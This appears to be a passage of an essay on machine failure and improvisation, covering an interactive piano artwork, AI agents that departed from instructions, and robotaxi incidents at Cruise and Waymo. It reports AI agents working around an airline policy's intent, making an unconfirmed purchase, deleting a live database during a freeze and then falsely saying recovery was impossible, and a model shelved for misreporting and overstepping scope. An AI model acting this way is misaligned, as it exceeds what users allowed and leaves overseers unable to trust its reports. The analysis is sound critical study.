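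A failed challenge phrase is often not an error. Benford and colleagues explain that the performance would be dull and predictable if the pianist played every phrase correctly. A phrase can fail because the pianist slipped, because the software did not recognise correct playing, or because the pianist meant it to fail, as Hazzard and colleagues found. The software may respond to all three in the same way, just as a resident who finds a delivery robot in a hedge cannot tell why it is there.

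The pianists had four strategies for dealing with the piano. They could try to "tame" it, "game" it by exploiting its weaknesses, or "ride" it by improvising around whatever it did. They could also "become" it by conforming strictly to its requirements, as if they were one of its components. Hazzard and colleagues call this last one "serving".

In all four, the pianist is the one who adapts. When the piano recognises a phrase, it responds with music and effects that the composer prepared, so *Climb!* is good evidence that a machine's failures can prompt people to improvise, but weak evidence that machines should improvise themselves.

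One of the paper's co-authors, Craig Vear, has built musical robots that come closer to doing so. They are meant to cope with changes in the music in real time and to maintain several goals at once. Under Vear's principles, the robots should be surprising and mischievous rather than obedient. One robot nevertheless has only a few specific movements, which give it a recognisable character. Musicians reportedly came to trust the robots over repeated sessions, as they learned how each one behaved. A partner can therefore surprise musicians from one note to the next while behaving predictably enough overall for them to play with it.

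### The argument for welcoming failure

Benford and colleagues argue that designers of autonomous systems should consider improvisation as well as failure, and that a system might even fail deliberately for artistic effect. Engineers normally try to prevent failures or remove their causes, but the group argues that this does not make a system successful in the eyes of the people around it. One of them watched a self-parking car manoeuvre into a very tight space, but it took so long that a queue of traffic formed behind it. The car completed its technical task but failed socially, which a designer who counted only parking errors would have missed.

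The argument is most persuasive about plans. Drawing on Lucy Suchman's book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the group observes that plans often break down when people try to carry them out. People then use them as resources for deciding what to do next, rather than as strict procedures. Once the scaffold blocked the pavement, the delivery robot could no longer follow its mapped route step by step, but the route still showed where the robot had to rejoin the pavement and which door it had to reach.

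If plans will break down anyway, recovering from breakdowns deserves as much attention as preventing them. When the Disklavier stayed silent, the pianists recovered because they could play without it. People also need some experience of a machine's failures to learn how far they can rely on it. Benford and colleagues compare this with rough play, in which children learn to fall and collide and so cope better with serious collisions later. They add that household robots that always avoid contact could box people in.

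The evidence for these ideas comes mainly from art projects, several of them the group's own, and from anecdotes such as the parking car. Three pianists are enough to show that failure can be useful in a performance, but not how often it would be useful in a warehouse or a hospital. The group presents its ideas as provocations and says only that they might apply beyond art.

An obvious objection to improvisation in safety-critical work is that the people harmed by a failure may get nothing from it. An apology cannot undo a surgical robot's wrong incision, though it might be enough from a pianist whose concert never happened. Even a brilliant recovery may come too late. Operators of dangerous machinery also rely on fixed emergency procedures because these let colleagues know what to expect, which they would not if the response were improvised.

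Benford and colleagues call it "dangerous" to suggest that a safety-critical system might fail on purpose. They answer that every autonomous system belongs to a larger system of people and equipment, which can keep everyone safe when one part fails. The needs of that larger system determine whether improvisation may replace an established emergency measure. Their answer is reasonable, but they still accept the core of the objection, since somebody must set the outer limits before the machine starts. Engineers can do this, for example, by adding a monitor that can take control from an unpredictable program, as they did for AI pilots in the X-62A fighter.

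### Limits beforehand and judgement afterwards

Control improvisation requires a designer to state, before the program produces anything, what is forbidden, what is preferable and how much variety is enough. The designer then gets a proof that covers every run. The proof does not show whether a permitted melody is worth hearing, and it cannot cover a quality that nobody can define precisely.

With *Climb!*, performers and listeners make that judgement during or after the performance. An app shows the audience when a challenge is coming and whether the pianist succeeded. A study found that audiences' interpretations developed gradually over repeated performances. Listeners may also disagree, which is acceptable at a concert. But such judgements come too late to prevent the behaviour being judged, and they depend on somebody paying attention.

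Some artworks combine the two approaches. The Broncomatic, another of the works that Benford and colleagues discuss, is a robotic rodeo bull that moves according to its rider's breathing and gradually bucks harder to throw the rider off. Riders decide afterwards whether the experience was exciting or merely uncomfortable, but the organisers provide for their safety in advance. They surround the bull with an inflatable cushioned arena, give riders safety equipment and have an operator watch with a shut-down control.

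## Software agents that departed from their instructions

Companies often rely on written instructions to control software agents, whereas the organisers of the robotic bull could put cushions around it. Of three cases in 2025, only the first could seriously be called improvisation. In that case, an agent found a way round an airline's ban on changing cheap tickets. Another agent bought a carton of eggs that its user had only asked it to find, and a third deleted a company's live database despite being told to change nothing.

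### A flight change that the test expected the agent to refuse

The airline case comes from τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test used in Princeton's reliability study. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline section with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools for reading the database and six for changing it, and it must follow a written policy.

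Two of the policy's rules matter here, and both come from the original test, *τ-bench* (2024). Customers cannot change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can on other tickets if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. Customers with any ticket, including basic economy, can change cabins, such as to business class, if they keep the same flights and pay the difference in price. The booking software does not check whether a ticket qualifies for a flight change, so the agent must apply that rule itself.

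In one task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, first noted in its written reasoning that the policy ruled this out. It then noted that any customer may change cabins. The agent could therefore upgrade the ticket to ordinary economy or business class and then change the flights, because the ticket would no longer be basic economy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes this reasoning, including the remark that the customer would have to pay more.

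As in the original test, the score depends mainly on the final state of the database. Here the task's author expected the agent to refuse, which would have left the booking unchanged. The agent instead upgraded the booking and changed its dates, so the database did not match the expected state and the test recorded a failure.

Anthropic describes a second way around the rule in the model's system card, a technical report published with the model. The model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Nobody had told it to look for such workarounds, and several versions that Anthropic tested during development kept finding them.

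### Good service or evasion

The policy allowed each step of the upgrade route and did not forbid combining them. The customer would get the new dates, and the airline would be paid for a better cabin. A human clerk who knew about this option and didn't mention it would be giving poor service. The original τ-bench also includes an example in which the agent refuses to change a ticket but offers to cancel it and book another, so its designers did not object to every indirect route.

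But an airline can sell basic economy cheaply because the buyer gives up the right to change flights. If every agent offers to upgrade the ticket so that the flights can be changed, the restriction affects only customers who don't ask. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $100 and an ordinary economy ticket $160. A customer who upgrades, changes the flights and stays in economy has paid $60 for the change. But the system card mentions that the model could also move the customer back to basic economy afterwards. If the airline then refunded the $60, the customer would have changed flights at no extra cost. The case for calling this good service is therefore much weaker when the agent also downgrades the ticket.

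Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement, but in its system card it described the result as something the policy was meant to prevent, and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. In the announcement, it added that finding clever ways around intended constraints could in other contexts count as reward hacking, which means satisfying a rule or a score in a way its designers did not want. The term does not fit perfectly here, because the workaround lowered the model's score.

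Anthropic also suggests that empathy drove the behaviour. In one run, a simulated customer needed new dates after a death in the family, and the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". That sentence is weak evidence that empathy caused the workaround. If sad stories do make workarounds more likely, customers could learn to tell them, which would be a practical problem for an airline.

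Neither reading can be proved right, because the airline is fictional. It has a written policy but no managers who could explain what the policy was meant to achieve. When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out every path to a changed flight, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model was responding to a gap in the text and would respect a clear ban. But a company can add such a ban only if it has noticed the gap. If it hasn't, an agent that cannot ask a supervisor, as a human clerk could, has to guess what the company wants.

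### Correcting the test

Anthropic made its own corrected version of the airline tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original version and 87.8% on the corrected one, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70% to 77.4%. The corrected version showed a difference of about ten points between the two models that the original had not. The corrections also fixed other faults, so the loopholes account for only part of the change. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but it advised against using the airline section to compare models.

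Sierra, which runs the benchmark, released a new version in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits many of the revisions to outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and to contributions, including several from Anthropic.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) points out that the new version still leaves the main question open. Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks but did not change the policy. Two of the revised tasks depend on whether an agent may upgrade a ticket and then change its flights. The expected answer now permits this workaround in one task but not in the other. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any similar future tasks.

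Cao found 15 loopholes in the airline policy by reading it clause by clause, and judged that they affected seven of the 50 tasks. Three models each attempted every task four times. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of its runs on the other 43 tasks but only 32.1% on these seven, while the success rates of the two weaker models fell by only about five points each. Cao takes this to suggest that the seven tasks penalise a particular way of resolving ambiguity, since the strongest model's success rate should not fall the most on tasks that are merely hard. GPT-5 also tried workarounds most often. The evidence is limited because each model had only 28 runs on the seven tasks. Cao also confirmed loopholes only in tasks where at least one run had failed, which by itself lowers the average success rate for that group.

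The test's retail section had two gaps in its policy, but neither affected a result. Once an agent had modified an order, the software changed the order's status and rejected further changes, so no agent could act on the unclear rule. The airline software left most such decisions to the agent. Cao concludes that a gap in a policy causes trouble only when the tools also allow the agent to use it. But Cao had only two sections to compare, and the airline's rules were both more complicated and less strictly enforced, so Cao could not separate the effects of complexity and enforcement.

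### Operator buys eggs

Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It made a purchase he had not asked for, whereas the customer in the airline task had wanted the new flights. Fowler's column, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, also describes a success, in which Operator kept him from falling for a misleading price from the cable company Comcast.

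Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search. It then ordered a carton without his permission, and the eggs arrived. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the order cost $31.43, and Operator bypassed a safeguard, publicly described by OpenAI, that required the user to confirm a purchase before the agent made it.

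Fowler's request was arguably ambiguous, since someone who asks about delivery and supplies an address probably wants eggs. A confirmation step exists to resolve this kind of doubt, and if Fowler had wanted the eggs, answering would have taken him a few seconds. It is also hard to argue that Operator served his purpose, because he had asked for the cheapest eggs and described what he got as expensive.

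OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. It said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask. The word "occasionally" suggests that the agent usually asked for confirmation, but that nothing in the software prevented it from making a purchase without one. In the terms of control improvisation, confirmation was a soft constraint, although users had reason to expect a hard one.

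OpenAI had also said in its launch post that Operator would hand control back to the user when it got stuck. This safeguard could not have helped Fowler, because Operator met no obstacle. An agent that asks for help only when stuck will not ask before an unwanted action that it can easily carry out.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent 12 days testing it in public. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. But on the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reports, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database.

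Deleting the data was an error, not improvisation, on any reading of the instruction. Lemkin had left no gap for the agent to fill, and the deletion did not serve anything he wanted. The design was part of the cause, because the agent could change the live database while doing development work, and the freeze was stated only in a conversation.

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze. The agent said it had and listed its actions. In messages quoted by California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, it called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment" and acknowledged violating his instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, so that part of the agent's account was true.

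The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the project, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit had been wrong and the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

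Whether the agent invented its answer or was mistaken makes little difference to the owner of the data. If Lemkin had believed the answer, he might have given up on data that he could still restore. The California Insider article repeats the false claim that the changes could not be rolled back, a few lines before it reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups.

According to NDTV, Lemkin also complained more broadly that the agent had kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied to him. These are one customer's claims, and much of the reported detail about the incident comes from his posts and the agent's own messages. The agent's explanations of why it acted deserve particular caution, because a language model asked an accusing question can produce a fluent confession whether or not it describes the real cause.

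Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review of what had happened. Fortune lists three changes that Replit announced:

- The platform would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one.
- Replit would improve its rollback system.
- A new planning-only mode would let users discuss a project with the agent without putting live code at risk.

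Separating the databases does the most to prevent a repeat, since it works even if an agent ignores its instructions. Better rollback reduces the harm after a mistake. The planning mode lets users enforce something like Lemkin's freeze instead of only asking for it.

### What separates the three cases

All three agents did something nobody had planned, and in each case the software allowed it. The cases differ in what the agent had permission to do, whether anyone could undo the action, who paid for it and what the agent reported.

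| | Airline agent | Operator | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The policy allowed each step and did not mention the combination. | The user asked for a search. Buying required his confirmation. | The user had forbidden all changes. |
| **Reversibility** | In a real airline, staff could restore the booking only while the old seats were free. | The eggs arrived before anyone stopped the order. | The data came back, although the agent had said this was impossible. |
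| **Who bears the cost** | The customer pays for the upgrade, and the airline loses the effect of its restriction. | The user paid $31.43. | The user lost time and, for a while, his data. Replit offered a refund. |
| **Reporting** | The model set out its plan openly in its reasoning. | The agent did not ask before paying. | The agent admitted the deletion but gave false information about recovery. |

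An agent's ability to take an action is easy to confuse with permission to take it. Fowler's logins let Operator buy eggs, but he had supplied them for a search. Replit's agent could delete the database, although its user had told it not to change anything. Initiative is easiest to defend when the instructions don't address the action, as in the airline case. Even then, the omission may mean that the author would have approved, would have objected, or never thought about it.

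An agent that misjudges its authority does less damage if its actions can be reversed. It can make several mistakes while looking up a booking and do little harm, but if it cancels the booking, the customer may lose the seat. On the original τ-bench, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional departure in a step that changed the database cut the odds of success on airline tasks by up to 92%. For an agent with an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1), a 92% cut would leave a 24% chance (odds of 0.32 to 1). Part of this effect comes from the scoring, which would count Opus 4.5's upgrade as a harmful departure even if the airline would have welcomed it.

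An agent also needs permission from the people who would lose something by its action. Fowler could have approved his own purchase. The airline's customer could approve the extra $60 but could not waive the airline's restriction, so the customer's agreement would not have been enough for the agent to go ahead.

A truthful report cannot justify an unauthorised act, but it lets people repair the damage and decide how much freedom to allow the agent next time. An untruthful report is harmful even when the act was harmless, because the owner can no longer rely on the agent to learn what it has done. The Replit agent made both an admission and a statement about rollback, and only outside evidence showed which was true. This suggests that an agent's reports should be checked.

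A simple calculation connects these marks to the decision whether to ask first. Suppose that asking costs the user an amount a, that the chance the user would object to the action is p, and that an unwanted action would cost C. Asking is worthwhile when

p × C > a

Suppose a question takes ten cents' worth of Fowler's attention and an unwanted order costs him $31.43. Operator should then ask whenever the chance that he would object is above about 0.3%. If the action could destroy a database worth $100,000, the threshold falls to one in a million. If the user can undo the action with five cents' worth of effort, the agent should proceed without asking, because the question would cost more than a mistake.

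The calculation does not apply to an action that the user has explicitly forbidden, because the user has already answered the question. It also requires sensible estimates of p and C. An agent that is wrong about whether a deletion is reversible, as Replit's was, will also be wrong about C.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because of two problems with the model's behaviour. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, without checking back first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation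 or for telling users about its work.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at completing complex tasks and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But it sometimes carried on without asking and used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles.

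The cases from 2025 show the same tension. The model had to keep trying after it met the first rule to find the upgrade route for the airline's customer, but a model that tries to work around every barrier may continue through a code freeze. If a developer rewards an agent only for finishing tasks, asking counts against the agent but unwanted actions do not, so the agent has a reason to ask less often than its users would like.

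None of these reports states how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped or how much worse it was than its predecessor, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the problem. Even so, OpenAI was willing to hold back a more capable model partly for these reasons. The decision came amid wider concern about agents exceeding their limits, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also halted training of its most powerful models the week before, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the company regards the shelving as a separate matter.

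At the end of September, OpenAI planned to keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Its trainers will therefore have to decide in many cases whether an agent should have continued or asked, and some will be as debatable as the case of the airline ticket.

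## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

Driverless cars also have to choose between carrying on and stopping to ask for help. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi (a driverless taxi) belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

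Cruise (2024) commissioned two reports on the crash and published them in a filing to a California regulator. A law firm wrote one, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, which analysed the technical causes. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and parts of the published text are blacked out. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and disputed some of their conclusions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

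### The accident second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The speed limit was 25 mph. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

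| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing and walks through the robotaxi's lane. | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's. | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She pauses because oncoming traffic blocks her way. | About 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan after tumbling over its bonnet and onto its roof. | 17.9 |
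| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. The car is 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point where it will hit her. | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer right. | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her. | 18.6 |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. | Slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops. | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over with the woman underneath. | Up to 7.7 |
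| +5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car. | Slowing |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good. | 0 |

The software had been tracking the woman for half a minute. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan showed a possible collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her repeatedly, and it last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

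The software then had to determine which side of the car had been hit. The car's lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, barely covered the area directly in front of the bumper. Only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

This mistake determined what the car did next. After a frontal collision with a person, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Cruise had designed it to respond to this kind of side collision by stopping at the edge of the outermost lane, away from traffic. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software calculated that the car still had to move.

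The software needed the pedestrian's location to decide differently. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the decision, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, making the left rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated this mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the robotaxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The software never detected that a person was trapped, so it was right to stop only by luck.

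Within five seconds of the impact, Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was already pulling over. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### The recall and the software change

The following month, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) identifies the defect as a collision detection system that could make the car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise said the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated software. The company had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service.

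The change addressed the dragging, but the recall describes no change to how the cars behaved before a collision, such as accelerating while a pedestrian crossed in front of them.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that this defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen independently, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, although a single event isn't enough to determine the rate.

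California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, largely because the company had not explained that its car dragged the pedestrian. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging when the company met regulators the morning after the accident. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The law firm found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators.

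### Faults, insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Two international standards cover different kinds of safety hazards in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether from a failed part or a software fault. Engineers model the system, work out what each fault could lead to, and add measures such as a backup. ISO 21448, the standard behind the distinction between malfunction and functional insufficiency, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has failed, including those from foreseeable misuse.

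An insufficiency can stay hidden until particular circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions, expose it. For example, a camera that cannot handle glare (the insufficiency) may work well for months and then miss a pedestrian in front of a low sun (the triggering condition).

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car may meet by whether its developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

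| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Tests show that the car stops for a pedestrian on an ordinary crossing. | Tests show that the car misses pedestrians in front of a low sun. |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope with a carnival float, but nobody has thought of testing it. | The car would misread a collision with someone lying on the ground, and nobody knows. |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. Testing and road experience can reveal unknown hazards, and engineers can then redesign the car or restrict where it operates. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater that its software had identified as possibly too deep. Waymo removed high-risk flood roads from its service areas while it worked on a technical solution.

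In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) point out that some unknown hazards will always remain in a complex system, and that ISO 21448 gives no method for setting an acceptable number. They also argue that a car must be able to cope with events nobody foresaw, as well as known triggering conditions. Engineers can design a car to stay still after hitting something it cannot identify, even if they never imagined a woman falling from the roof of a Nissan.

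### Classifying the accident

The Nissan's impact was an outside event that started the triggering condition. It led to a person lying close to the front of the robotaxi with one leg raised to the side, a position that exposed the limits of the car's sensors. It is less clear whether Cruise could have known about the hazard. According to Koopman, staff called tracking a pedestrian in this kind of impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But engineers can measure the blind area around a lidar before a car leaves the workshop, so at least the sensors' insufficiency was discoverable.

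Exponent and Koopman disagree most about the robotaxi's behaviour before it hit the woman. It sped up by 8 mph while she was walking through its lane, because a trained model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must take due care and slow down, or take other necessary action, for a pedestrian on a crossing. Exponent counts the car's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter its lane as a contributing factor, but adds that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Both descriptions fit a functional insufficiency, but Exponent and Koopman differ over whether the car should only match a human driver or make use of its faster reactions.

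The same disagreement affects the late braking. The woman landed in front of the robotaxi 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculates that it had to start braking by then to avoid contact. It started about half a second later. A car that reacted only to her landing would therefore have had no time to spare, but one that reacted to the Nissan hitting her would have had 2.1 seconds. Exponent concludes that contact may have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

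The clearest functional insufficiency is that the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The right front camera had issued a recalibration request that morning, but technicians cleaned and tested the sensors before the car went out. In its recall, Cruise called the problem a "defect" and said that every unit had it, but a recall can cover a design shortcoming as well as a broken part. One could still call the misclassification a malfunction, since the collision detection system was meant to identify the side of an impact and got it wrong. That label depends on whether Cruise had specified that the system must work when the lidars' view was blocked.

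The wrong label on the map comes closest to a malfunction, because it was bad data that someone could correct without redesigning anything. Exponent lists it as a contributing factor but not as a software fault. Koopman replies that maps will inevitably contain errors and that a car has to cope with them. On that view, the design was insufficient because it let the car rely on the label after a collision.

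The car pulled over as Cruise intended it to after a side impact, but the software had misclassified the collision. Like the detour of the delivery robot with the wet camera, this was a planned response triggered by a detection error, so it was not improvisation. In its recall, Cruise treated the problem as one of detection. Koopman also objects to the planned response. He thinks a car should not move by itself after hitting a presumed person, and should wait briefly for its remote staff. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred quick pull-overs because people had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic.

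None of these steps would have caused the dragging alone. The car would have stayed still if the software had recognised a frontal impact, and probably also if the map had been right. Burton and McDermid call a failure systemic when it comes from interactions between a system's parts and its surroundings. An engineer who checked the robotaxi's parts one by one could have passed them all and missed the combination.

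Machine learning also explains only part of the accident. Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that engineers should separate risks specific to AI from risks that any system faces in an open context. The confident prediction about the woman's path came from a trained model, and such models can be hard to inspect. But the blocked lidars, the map and the Nissan's driver would also have caused problems for a car with entirely handwritten software.

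### Waymo and the school buses

Cruise's accident followed a rare chain of events, but Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with a simple rule in a common situation. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that, in the reported incident, one of the company's cars had come out of a side street and failed to remain stopped for such a bus.

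Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the company installed a software fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. On 2 December, its safety board reviewed the problem again, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to issue a formal recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

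The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. Five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those five violations do not prove that the fix failed.

Stronger evidence came a year later, on 9 November 2026, when NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if a later update fixed what the first had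 not, but citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

In ISO 21448's terms, a stopped school bus has been a known hazardous situation for these cars since autumn 2025 at the latest. The hazard persisted after it was discovered and after a remedy was announced. An observer on the street cannot tell whether the cause is a programming fault, which would fall under ISO 26262, or a weakness in how the software interprets a bus that it has already stopped for. Software may not be the only cause. Head Topics reports that in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus but then drove on after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

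### Waymo and the power cut

In December 2025, a fire cut the power in part of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at the junctions and blocked streets. One emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 robotaxis, according to Head Topics. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo later explained that it had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late. Each request was a sensible precaution for a single car at a broken light. The blockage was a systemic failure in Burton and McDermid's sense because it resulted from the combination of a citywide power cut, a whole fleet designed to make such requests, and a limited number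 of staff.

Cruise's robotaxi injured the pedestrian further by moving out of traffic, while Waymo's cars delayed an emergency vehicle by staying in it. No single fixed response would have suited both situations, so a developer can't make a car safe simply by programming it to stop whenever it is uncertain.

### When a car may cross a solid line

A car that follows every traffic rule sometimes gets stuck. Suppose a lorry has broken down in a narrow two-way street with a solid line down the middle. A robotaxi behind it can wait for a recovery truck or cross the line to get past. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and then cross.

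Crossing a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle is legal in some places. Britain's Highway Code allows it if it is necessary and the road is clear. A robotaxi that would not cross the line in those conditions in Britain would have an incomplete version of the law. In *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, practical guidance for autonomous vehicles, Gadd identifies incomplete rulebooks as one way cars end up in situations that nobody accounted for. The first remedy is to write the missing exception into the car's rules.

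Where the law has no exception, the case for crossing depends on what the rule is for. A solid line keeps drivers out of the path of oncoming vehicles. If the robotaxi's sensors cover enough of the road ahead to rule out oncoming traffic, crossing at low speed creates little of the danger the line is meant to prevent. The lorry must also be blocking the lane, not waiting at the back of a queue at a red light. By this reasoning, the Waymo cars had no excuse for passing school buses. That rule exists because children may step out from behind the bus, and the danger is present whenever pupils are getting on or off.

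Whether there is a good reason to cross is a separate question from who may decide to cross. The passenger cannot consent on behalf of oncoming drivers. The company could decide in advance, but it profits from shorter journeys, so it has an interest in finding exceptions. Since 2021, Germany has required a person to decide each case. If a driverless car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it. The car must still refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone.

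Waymo has run into two weaknesses of relying on people in this way. The remote worker made a mistake in the school bus case, and staff could not answer fast enough during the power cut. Human approval works best for rare obstructions that affect one car at a time. For common ones, regulators would do better to settle the exceptions beforehand and have companies report how often their cars use them.

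### A worked ranking of rules

Engineers can settle exceptions beforehand by ranking a car's rules, which determines which rule gives way when two conflict. Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy proposed such rankings, called "rulebooks", in 2019. Each rule has a score for how badly a planned manoeuvre would violate it. The car compares its options on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. The ranking can also leave some pairs of rules unordered, so that different places can rank them differently.

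In an invented example of this ranking for the broken-down lorry, a recovery truck will arrive in 10 minutes, a cyclist is approaching in the other lane, and the pavement is empty.

| Rule, from most to least important | Wait for the truck | Drive along the pavement | Cross the line now | Cross after the cyclist has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep 1.5 metres away from people | 0 | 0 | 0.5 metres too close | 0 |
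| 2. Stay off the pavement | 0 | 15 metres | 0 | 0 |
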